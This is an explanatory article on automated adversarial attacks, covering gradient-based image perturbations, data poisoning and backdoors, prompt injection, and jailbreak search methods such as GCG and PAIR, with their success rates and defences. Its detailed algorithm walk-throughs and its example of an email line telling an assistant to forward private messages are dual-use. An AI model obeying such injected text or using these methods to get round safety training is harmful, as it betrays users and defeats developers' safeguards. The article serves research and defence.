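# AI-generated adversarial prompts, perturbations and poisoned data, and whether attack automation outpaces defence

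## What adversarial attacks are and which parts of them can be automated

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by tampering with the inputs it receives in use or the data it learns from. These systems learn their behaviour from examples, which leaves them with weak spots that no programmer put there. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the field by attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the systems. A stolen password or a bug in the server belongs to ordinary computer security. Finding a weak spot takes a lot of trial and error, and optimisation algorithms and other machine-learning systems now do much of that work.

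### Altered images, hostile text, poisoned data

Researchers have made a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) mistake one real road sign for another by adding a few black and white stickers, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. Drivers still read the sign correctly. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation, which is usually small enough for a person to overlook. The attack happens after training, when the model is in use, and the attacker needs to control only what the camera sees.

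Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An adversarial prompt is text that someone writes or computes to make such a model break its rules. Adversarial prompts come in a few forms, which differ mostly in who attacks whom.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and the user gets the content anyway, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. A prompt injection overrides the model's legitimate instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. It is indirect if it is in something the model reads while doing a task. For example, an email might contain a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages to a stranger, and the assistant follows it while summarising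 the inbox. In this case the user is the victim and may never see the injected text.

Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that inserts commands into a database through a form field. All these attacks happen while the model is in use. For a jailbreak or a direct injection, an attacker only needs to be able to send the model a message, while an indirect injection requires control of a page, email or file that the model will read.

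Data poisoning usually happens earlier, during training, when the attacker adds or changes data so that the model later misbehaves. Publishers of large datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards trains on the attacker's material. The term also covers tampering with documents that a model retrieves to answer a question, which leaves the training data unchanged.

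One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger might be a small white square for an image classifier or a particular phrase for a language model. The attacker therefore has to not only influence the training data but also get the trigger into an input later.

### Access and scoring

The ways an attacker can search for an attack depend on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish black-box attackers who can see the model's scores for each possible token or label from those who see only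 the finished answer.

An attacker without white-box access to a model usually computes the attack on a substitute model, then uses it on the real target. An attack that also succeeds on a model it wasn't made against is said to transfer. This happens surprisingly often, though attacking the target directly works better. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested transfer on networks that read handwritten digits. Altered digits computed directly against an ordinary network fooled it 89.4% of the time, while those computed on a similar but more robust network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Transfer also lets attackers use models with published weights to develop attacks on models without them.

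The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its goal within a stated number of attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts a case as lost if at least one attack on it succeeds. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed.

An attack's success rate on a single attempt does not determine its success rate over many attempts. Suppose an email assistant is tested on 100 tasks, each with a hostile instruction hidden in one of the emails, and the attack works in 2 of them on a single attempt, a rate of 2%. If every attempt on every task has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that a task withstands 100 attempts is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the attack success rate rises to about 87%. If instead the attack always works on the same 2 tasks and never on the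 other 98, the rate after 100 attempts is still 2%.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%, so some test cases were probably much harder to break than others.

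The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same developer, Anthropic, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports lower rates for the newer Opus 5, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Those figures come from a different benchmark with a different cap on attempts, so they don't show how far the rate has fallen since Opus 4.5.

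How well a defence performs in testing also depends on how the attacks were chosen. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks that researchers reuse to test new defences. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for most of the 12 had originally been reported as near zero. Such testing is called red teaming when the system's owner consents to it.

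### Four degrees of automation

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them against the target, and uses the promising ones to build the next round. A person or a computer can run this loop, and it helps to distinguish four degrees of automation according to which parts the person has handed over.

The manual attacks on language models that Vassilev and colleagues list mostly exploit one of two weaknesses. Some create a conflict between behaviours the model was trained for, as when a role-play request sets following the user's instructions against refusing. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. People also make adversarial images by hand. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages,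 researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the researchers found no use of the optimisation methods from the research literature.

**An optimiser computes the attack.** The person expresses the goal as a number, and an algorithm adjusts the input to raise or lower it. With white-box access, the algorithm can follow the gradient. Without that access, it estimates the gradient from many queries or tries random changes and keeps those that help. The best-known optimiser for text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, which searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. Nasr and colleagues calculate that GCG needs 256,000 queries to find a 20-token string, from 500 steps of 512 queries each.

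**A model generates the attack.** In the usual set-up, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them and a judge model decides whether each answer counts as a success. The attacker needs only query access to the target. It may be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions, or developers may train it for the job by rewarding each success. Trained attackers tend to repeat one kind of attack that works, a fault called mode collapse. One remedy is self-play, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time so that old attacks stop working. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, and Wallace and colleagues report that it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did.

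**An agent writes the program that computes the attack.** An agent is a language model that can run code and act over many steps. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write and rewrite the optimiser that produces jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves. In a loop called autoresearch, the agent reads earlier results, proposes a new method, codes it, tests it on a fixed compute budget and tries again. Humans supply a scoring script, the budget and a library of more than 30 existing methods.

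All four degrees concern finding an attack, not delivering it. Wallace and colleagues give their attacker a slot to fill, such as one search result that the defending model is about to read. Outside the laboratory, someone still has to get that page in front of the assistant, buy the domain or put the stickers on the sign. Software may help with that too, but benchmark scores generally measure how well an attack works once it has been delivered.

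### Why images came first

Research on images went to the optimiser almost at once. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to compute adversarial examples, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues cut the search down to a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase J. The method changes every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that increases J, and η is the resulting perturbation. The effects of these small changes add up across thousands of pixels. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the perturbation changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, on a photograph that looked the same to a person.

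The strongest way to break an image classifier's defences was to write and run code that did what nobody could do by hand. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual. In most of computer security, tools assist but human ingenuity finds the best attacks. The exceptions are simple search problems such as password cracking, and attacking image classifiers turned out to be one of them.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why gradient-based attacks worked less well on language models than on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier tries to raise the loss on the correct label while keeping the perturbation small. Pixel values vary nearly continuously, so the gradient can guide each change, and the attack has succeeded if the label changes. Words are discrete, so a gradient can't move text in small steps, and there is no formula for "harmful" to optimise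 or to check success against. Researchers instead used substitute goals, such as making the answer likely to open with agreement, but a model can agree and then produce nothing useful. The optimisers also tended to produce gibberish, whereas many of the attacks that worked best relied on personas, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to express as a loss function.

According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), early gradient attacks on language models stalled because text is discrete. They first succeeded through images, when models began to accept images alongside text and attackers could optimise pixels again. GCG then made the search work on text itself, though it needed the number of queries given above. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still reported that expert humans routinely outperformed the automated methods.

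The human lead over automated attacks was never quite universal. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) analyses an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers tried to fool a text classifier by swapping single words. They at first appeared to succeed less often than the algorithms did, but they needed only a handful of queries, while the algorithms needed massive computation. This suggests that people used some knowledge of language that the algorithms lacked. A language model used as the attacker encodes much of that knowledge, which is probably why the third degree of automation has done what the second could not. GPT-Red beat human red-teamers on one set of indirect-injection scenarios, so its win gives only a rough date for the end of the human lead.

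### Two claims

Two claims depend on how far this automation has gone. The first is that automation makes threats harder for defenders to recognise, catalogue and measure as they change. Rando and colleagues make a similar argument, that progress in the field has become harder to track, but they attribute this to the nature of language models and partly to a shortage of good automated attacks.

The claim that attack automation outpaces defence means that attackers are gaining on defenders because automation helps attackers more. Defenders can run the same automated attack loops against their own systems before release, so testing the claim requires evidence about how fast both sides are improving. *Claudini* leaves open how automation on both sides will shift the balance.

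## Adversarial images made by optimisers and trained generators

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Software can differentiate nearly every step of this calculation, so anyone with white-box access can compute the gradient of the scores with respect to the pixels. The attacks below differ mostly in how they use this gradient.

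### One step along the gradient

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is called the fast gradient sign method. It adds the perturbation from the previous section to the original image x, giving x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where L is the loss. The attack computes the gradient with the same backward pass that training uses, but changes the image instead of the weights.

A linear classifier shows why such a small change can matter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the weights have an average absolute size of 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The attack moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each pixel lowers it by 0.001 on average, so the total falls by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. An image that scored 6 now scores −4,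 and its label changes from "cat" to "dog". The shift is ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its signs don't match those of the weights, so most of the contributions cancel. If every weight in the example had a size of 0.1, random changes of 0.01 would typically shift the total by about 0.1, a hundredth of the shift from the attack. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an adversarial one that looks cleaner.

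Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial images fool neural networks because designers build the networks from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. Their attack raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a neural network mislabel 87% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The limit on the change to each pixel, ε, was fairly large in both tests (0.25 for the digits and 0.1 for the photographs), though people could still read the digits.

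The linear explanation is probably incomplete. If it were right, a network's output would change linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the output bent along that line, and bent more often than it did in a random direction.

Those bends limit an attack that computes the gradient only once, because the gradient at the original image is a good guide only near that image. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the gradient-sign method produced error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories, for values of ε from 2 to 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Making the perturbation sixteen times as large therefore raised the error rate by about six percentage points at most.

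### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard test. It starts from a random point within ε of the original image and then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))),

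where α is the step size and Π, the projection, clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Take a pixel with an original value of 100, an ε of 8 and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105 and 107, and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.)

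A method that follows local gradients could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

If that is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks, so the defender can train against PGD. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20, so testing with the one-step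 attack alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. When ε was large, a network trained only on one-step examples learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

### Networks that output the perturbation

PGD runs a new optimisation for every image and needs the target's gradients each time. A generator network requires heavy computation only once, during training. It can then turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass, without access to the target.

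Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to alter images so that a classifier f gives a label t of the attacker's choice. They minimised a loss with two terms:

β · distance(g(x), x) + distance(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

The first term penalises changes to the image. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's output and a desired output r, which moves t to the top and keeps the other labels in their old order. The classifier's weights stay frozen, but gradients pass through it to g, which learns which changes work. β sets the trade-off between the two terms. When Baluja and Fischer lowered it from 0.01 to 0.001, one generator's success rate on handwritten digits rose from 69% to 96%, and the digits became visibly less faithful to the originals.

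AdvGAN, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a judge of realism. It borrows the set-up of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The full loss is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The three terms cover fooling, realism and size:

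- L_adv is the target classifier's loss with respect to the attacker's chosen label, so it falls as the classifier moves towards that label.
- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))], where G(x) is the perturbation, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, and E is the average over images. The discriminator tries to raise this term and the generator tries to lower it.
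- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)], which costs nothing until the perturbation's overall size exceeds a limit c.

Here α and β are weights on the terms. Realism also helped the images fool the model. On handwritten digits, the success rate was 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator. Xiao and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of ordinary photographs and their adversarial versions. The participants judged the adversarial version more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

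Xiao and colleagues found that a trained generator made 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the gradient-sign method and more than three hours for an optimiser that refines each image separately. These times exclude the generator's training.

The main drawback for the attacker is that these generators work less well against classifiers they were not trained to attack. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators fooled the digit classifier it was trained to attack 82.5% of the time, but fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. The rate was just 15.7% against one of these four that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once helped, with success rates of 34.7% and 64.1% on the other two. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also rates the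 transfer of these networks as fairly poor.

Generators can also learn to make nearly the same change to every image. On ImageNet, some of Baluja and Fischer's networks added a pattern that depended little on the input, such as a ghostly piece of a football in one corner. This worked for some target labels but almost never for "volcano".

AdvGAN was less successful against defended models. When Xiao and colleagues tested its images on adversarially trained classifiers, the images fooled them between 5.6% and 18.7% of the time on digits and between 14% and 29% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN beat the two older attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons, but none of the attacks was adapted to the defence, so these results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. In a public challenge to break a robust digit classifier from Mądry's laboratory, AdvGAN reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.9%. Mądry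 and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of their own robust digit network to 89.3% using PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. A generator can therefore come close to a many-step optimiser against the one model it was trained on. Its main weakness is that it has to be retrained when the model changes.

Attackers can also use diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Between steps, the attacker can use the target model's gradient to push the unfinished picture towards the wrong label, while the diffusion model keeps pulling it back towards something that looks like a photograph. In principle, the same method works on a vision-language model, which reads images and answers in text, if the attacker computes the loss on the answer. The method is slow because each picture needs many passes through a large network.

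The results of such attacks are hard to compare with those of PGD, because the attacker can make changes far larger than any small ε allows, such as altering the texture of a whole wall or the pattern on a shirt. The problem is partly with ε itself. The National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019) reports a talk by Joysula Rao of IBM, who pointed out that a standard measure of the distance between two images doesn't match what people see. The success rate of "natural-looking" attacks also depends on who judges what looks natural.

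Researchers applied generators to malware at about the same time as to images. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, assumed an attacker who can't see inside a malware detector. Their system, MalGAN, trains a substitute detector to imitate the real one and a generator to lower the substitute's estimate that a program is malicious. Hu and Tan report that MalGAN cut the real detector's detection rate to nearly zero, and that it was hard to defend the detector by retraining it on the altered examples. Computerworld called this the first known use of machine learning to create malware. That is somewhat overstated, because MalGAN alters a feature vector, a list of a program's properties, and only later systems altered the bytes of the file, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021). The difference matters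 because one wrong byte may stop a program from running, while an image with altered pixels is still an image.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had published many defences for image classifiers, but it was hard to tell which worked. PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and bad choices make a weak defence look strong. Researchers usually made those choices themselves when testing their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to take those choices away from them.

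Their first change was to the step size. Auto-PGD, their version of the algorithm, starts with large steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. An expert tuning the step size by hand would do roughly the same while watching the loss curve.

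The second change was to the loss. The usual one, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. If the model gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. A model can reach that state just by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. It then looks robust for no good reason, an effect that researchers call gradient masking. Croce and Hein used a ratio instead:

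DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, max z_i the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the model multiplies every score by 1,000, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by that factor, so the ratio stays the same.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses (using a version of the ratio that targets particular wrong labels) and adds two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. All the settings are fixed, and the user supplies only the model, the images and ε.

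Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. The accuracy of one digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. Using several kinds of attack helped because a model can look robust against one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% against Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss.

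There is also some evidence that AutoAttack misses little on at least one model. A mathematical proof showed that no permitted perturbation could push that model's accuracy below 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 93.96%. Most models have no such proof, and Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

AutoAttack automated the tuning of its four attacks, but people still invented them and decided which to combine. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a search algorithm to choose the combination too, drawing on AutoAttack's components. Experts still had to design new attacks for unusual defences, and a later benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, tests whether AI agents can do this.

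### Cameras, printers and unknown models

The attacks so far assume that the attacker gives the classifier an exact file, which isn't possible when the image comes from a camera. An ε of 8 out of 255 changes brightness by about 3%, and a passing cloud changes the light by far more. A printer shifts the colours, and the angle and distance change as a car drives towards a sign. Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described this problem at the same 2018 workshop as Rao. According to the National Academies, he cited a study in which ordinary image transformations were enough to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly again.

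Athalye's own method, expectation over transformation, builds the disturbance into the attack. The attacker doesn't know exactly how the image will look to the camera but can guess the range of likely rotations, distances and lighting. The optimiser then looks for one altered image x′ with the highest average loss over that range:

maximise E_t[L(t(x′), y)]

where t is a randomly drawn transformation and y the correct label. This still uses gradients, so the attacker needs a simulation of the transformations that a program can differentiate. Athalye showed a three-dimensional object with an altered surface texture that a classifier continued to get wrong as it turned. The method protects the attack only against conditions in the simulation, and robustness to many conditions tends to cost visibility. The stickers on the road sign in the previous section worked as a physical attack, but anyone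 could see them.

Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland suggested at the workshop that many of the real-world problems would disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm. That would help when a perturbation is too small for a person to notice, because the examiner would still read the image correctly. But it doesn't help with a car's vision system or a filter that handles millions of uploads, where no person looks at the images.

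Attackers outside the laboratory often don't know the model they are attacking. An easy solution is transfer, which means making adversarial images on one model and using them against another, but it can fail almost completely against a robust target. Mądry and colleagues made PGD images on an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tested them on the robust one, which still classified 86.0% correctly, compared with 87.3% for unaltered images. Images made on a second robust network reduced its accuracy to 64.2%.

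An attacker who can query the target classifier does better. Xiao and colleagues trained a local imitation of a hidden classifier, then trained the AdvGAN generator against it. When they trained the imitation only once, the attack succeeded against one CIFAR-10 classifier 10.3% of the time. The rate rose to 78.5% when they kept updating the imitation with the hidden classifier's answers to the generator's latest images. Athalye also reported successful attacks on Google's commercial image-recognition service, using gradients estimated from its answers. Operators can make both approaches harder by limiting or monitoring queries.

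### How robust image classifiers have become

AutoAttack made possible a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which scores every entry with the same attack and the same ε. An early version covered more than 120 models. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images a model classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes *RobustBench* as the most widely used benchmark of its kind as of July 2026.

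The longest record is for CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 out of 255:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |
| Best model in the 2020 evaluation | 89.7% | 59.5% | Croce and Hein |
| Leaderboard's top entry from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | Carlini |

The last row comes from a copy of the leaderboard that Carlini pasted into a test question for language models, so newer entries may have surpassed it. The leaderboard also lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack. For this entry it was the same 71.1%, so no known attack had beaten AutoAttack on it.

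These gains are real, and defenders made them against a test that stayed the same, but they needed a lot of synthetic data. The top two entries in that copy each trained on 50 million synthetic images, about a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set, and the title of the second credits better diffusion models. So image generators have helped defenders at least as visibly as they have helped attackers.

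The remaining gap is large. The 2023 model misclassified about 7% of ordinary images and 29% of attacked ones, on tiny pictures with ten possible labels. In the 2020 evaluation, accuracy under attack was lower on harder tasks. The best model on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, classified 28.4% of images correctly under attack, and an ImageNet model classified 27.6% correctly even with ε reduced to 4/255.

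Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Some researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that this trade-off is inherent, while others have argued that better training can remove it. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds that the most recent robust models are closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones were, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

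## Adversarial prompts found by gradient search and by language models

A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so attackers can't use gradients to adjust it in small steps as they can with an image. Some attackers use gradients to guess which tokens are worth trying, then test those guesses. Others have a language model write the prompt in ordinary sentences, which requires no gradients.

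### Searching over tokens

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments. The search needs a number to minimise. The probability of one complete harmful answer would be a poor choice, because a request has many possible answers and the chosen one may be far from the likeliest. Zou and colleagues instead fixed only the opening of the answer, a short phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. The loss is

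L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt with its suffix and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is then 4.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 5.4, and most of it comes from the first token. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to start by agreeing, and the bet is that a model that has started to agree will go on to provide the content.

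The opening has to repeat the request because, if it were a single agreeable word, the search could settle on a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke instead.

Each step of the algorithm changes one token:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
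2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens at each position. With 20 positions, that leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting prompt to get its actual loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one, so the estimates are often wrong. They are still accurate enough to narrow down which swaps to test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible swap would take 640,000 runs of the model per iteration, compared with 512 here. Zou and colleagues ran 500 iterations of 512 runs each, which gives the 256,000 evaluations per suffix mentioned earlier.

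A small difference in search design had a large effect. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the same gradient estimates and number of evaluations as GCG, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. GCG made Llama-2, an open model from Meta, output an exact harmful string in 57% of attempts, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. Two methods that optimise a continuous stand-in for the tokens never succeeded.

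An attacker can also run the search once and reuse the resulting suffix on new requests. Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. On Llama-2, this suffix worked for 84% of 100 new requests.

These rates depend on what counts as success. *Baseline Defenses*, following Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A model that agrees and then writes nonsense therefore counts as jailbroken, while one that complies but mentions that the act is illegal counts as having refused. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of rule with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 answers. The rule wrongly flagged 23% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks and missed 16% of those that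 were.

### Moving a suffix to a closed model

GCG needs white-box access because the first step uses the model's weights to compute gradients. The third step also needs the exact probability of each token in the opening, which many commercial services don't reveal. An attacker who wants to use GCG against a closed model has to compute the suffix on open models and hope it transfers.

Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests:

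| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes' success on commercial models is surprising, because they look like gibberish and those models split text into different tokens. Success rates vary widely, and an attacker can't easily predict them. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, often because GPT-4 asked what the user meant.

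Running the search longer can also make transfer worse. In one run, success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, even though the loss on the open models was still slowly improving. The suffix had started to overfit to the open models. An attacker can only find the best stopping point by testing suffixes on the target.

Transfer also seems to have become harder as developers updated their models. Chao and colleagues took GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on newer versions of the commercial models. The suffixes worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini, and never on two Claude models. The drop on GPT-4 is large, but the suffixes were prepared differently in the two tests, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

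### Language models that write the prompt

People who jailbreak models by hand write a persuasive prompt, read the refusal and try again, rather than searching over tokens. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write prompts to attack another. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in this early work. An attacker model given only instructions and a few examples writes varied prompts that mostly fail, but training it to succeed makes it write nearly the same prompt every time.

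Chao and colleagues kept the untrained attacker and added feedback. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), repeats a short loop:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt for a given harmful request.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker, which comments on what went wrong and writes a new prompt.

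PAIR's attacker model keeps the whole history, while the target gets each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel with three rounds each, for at most 90 queries per request. PAIR doesn't need access to the target's weights or output probabilities. Against Vicuna, it took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents per successful jailbreak, whereas GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

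PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It did badly against Llama-2 (4%) and two Claude models (3% and 0%), all of which had extensive safety training. So in 2023 and early 2024, success depended far more on the target model than on which of these two attacks was used.

PAIR's prompts also transferred to other models better than GCG's suffixes. Those that PAIR found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG. Chao and colleagues think this is because the prompts are meaningful, and models trained on similar text are vulnerable to similar stories. Readable text is also harder to filter. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model considers very improbable, cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Neither attack had been adapted to the filter.

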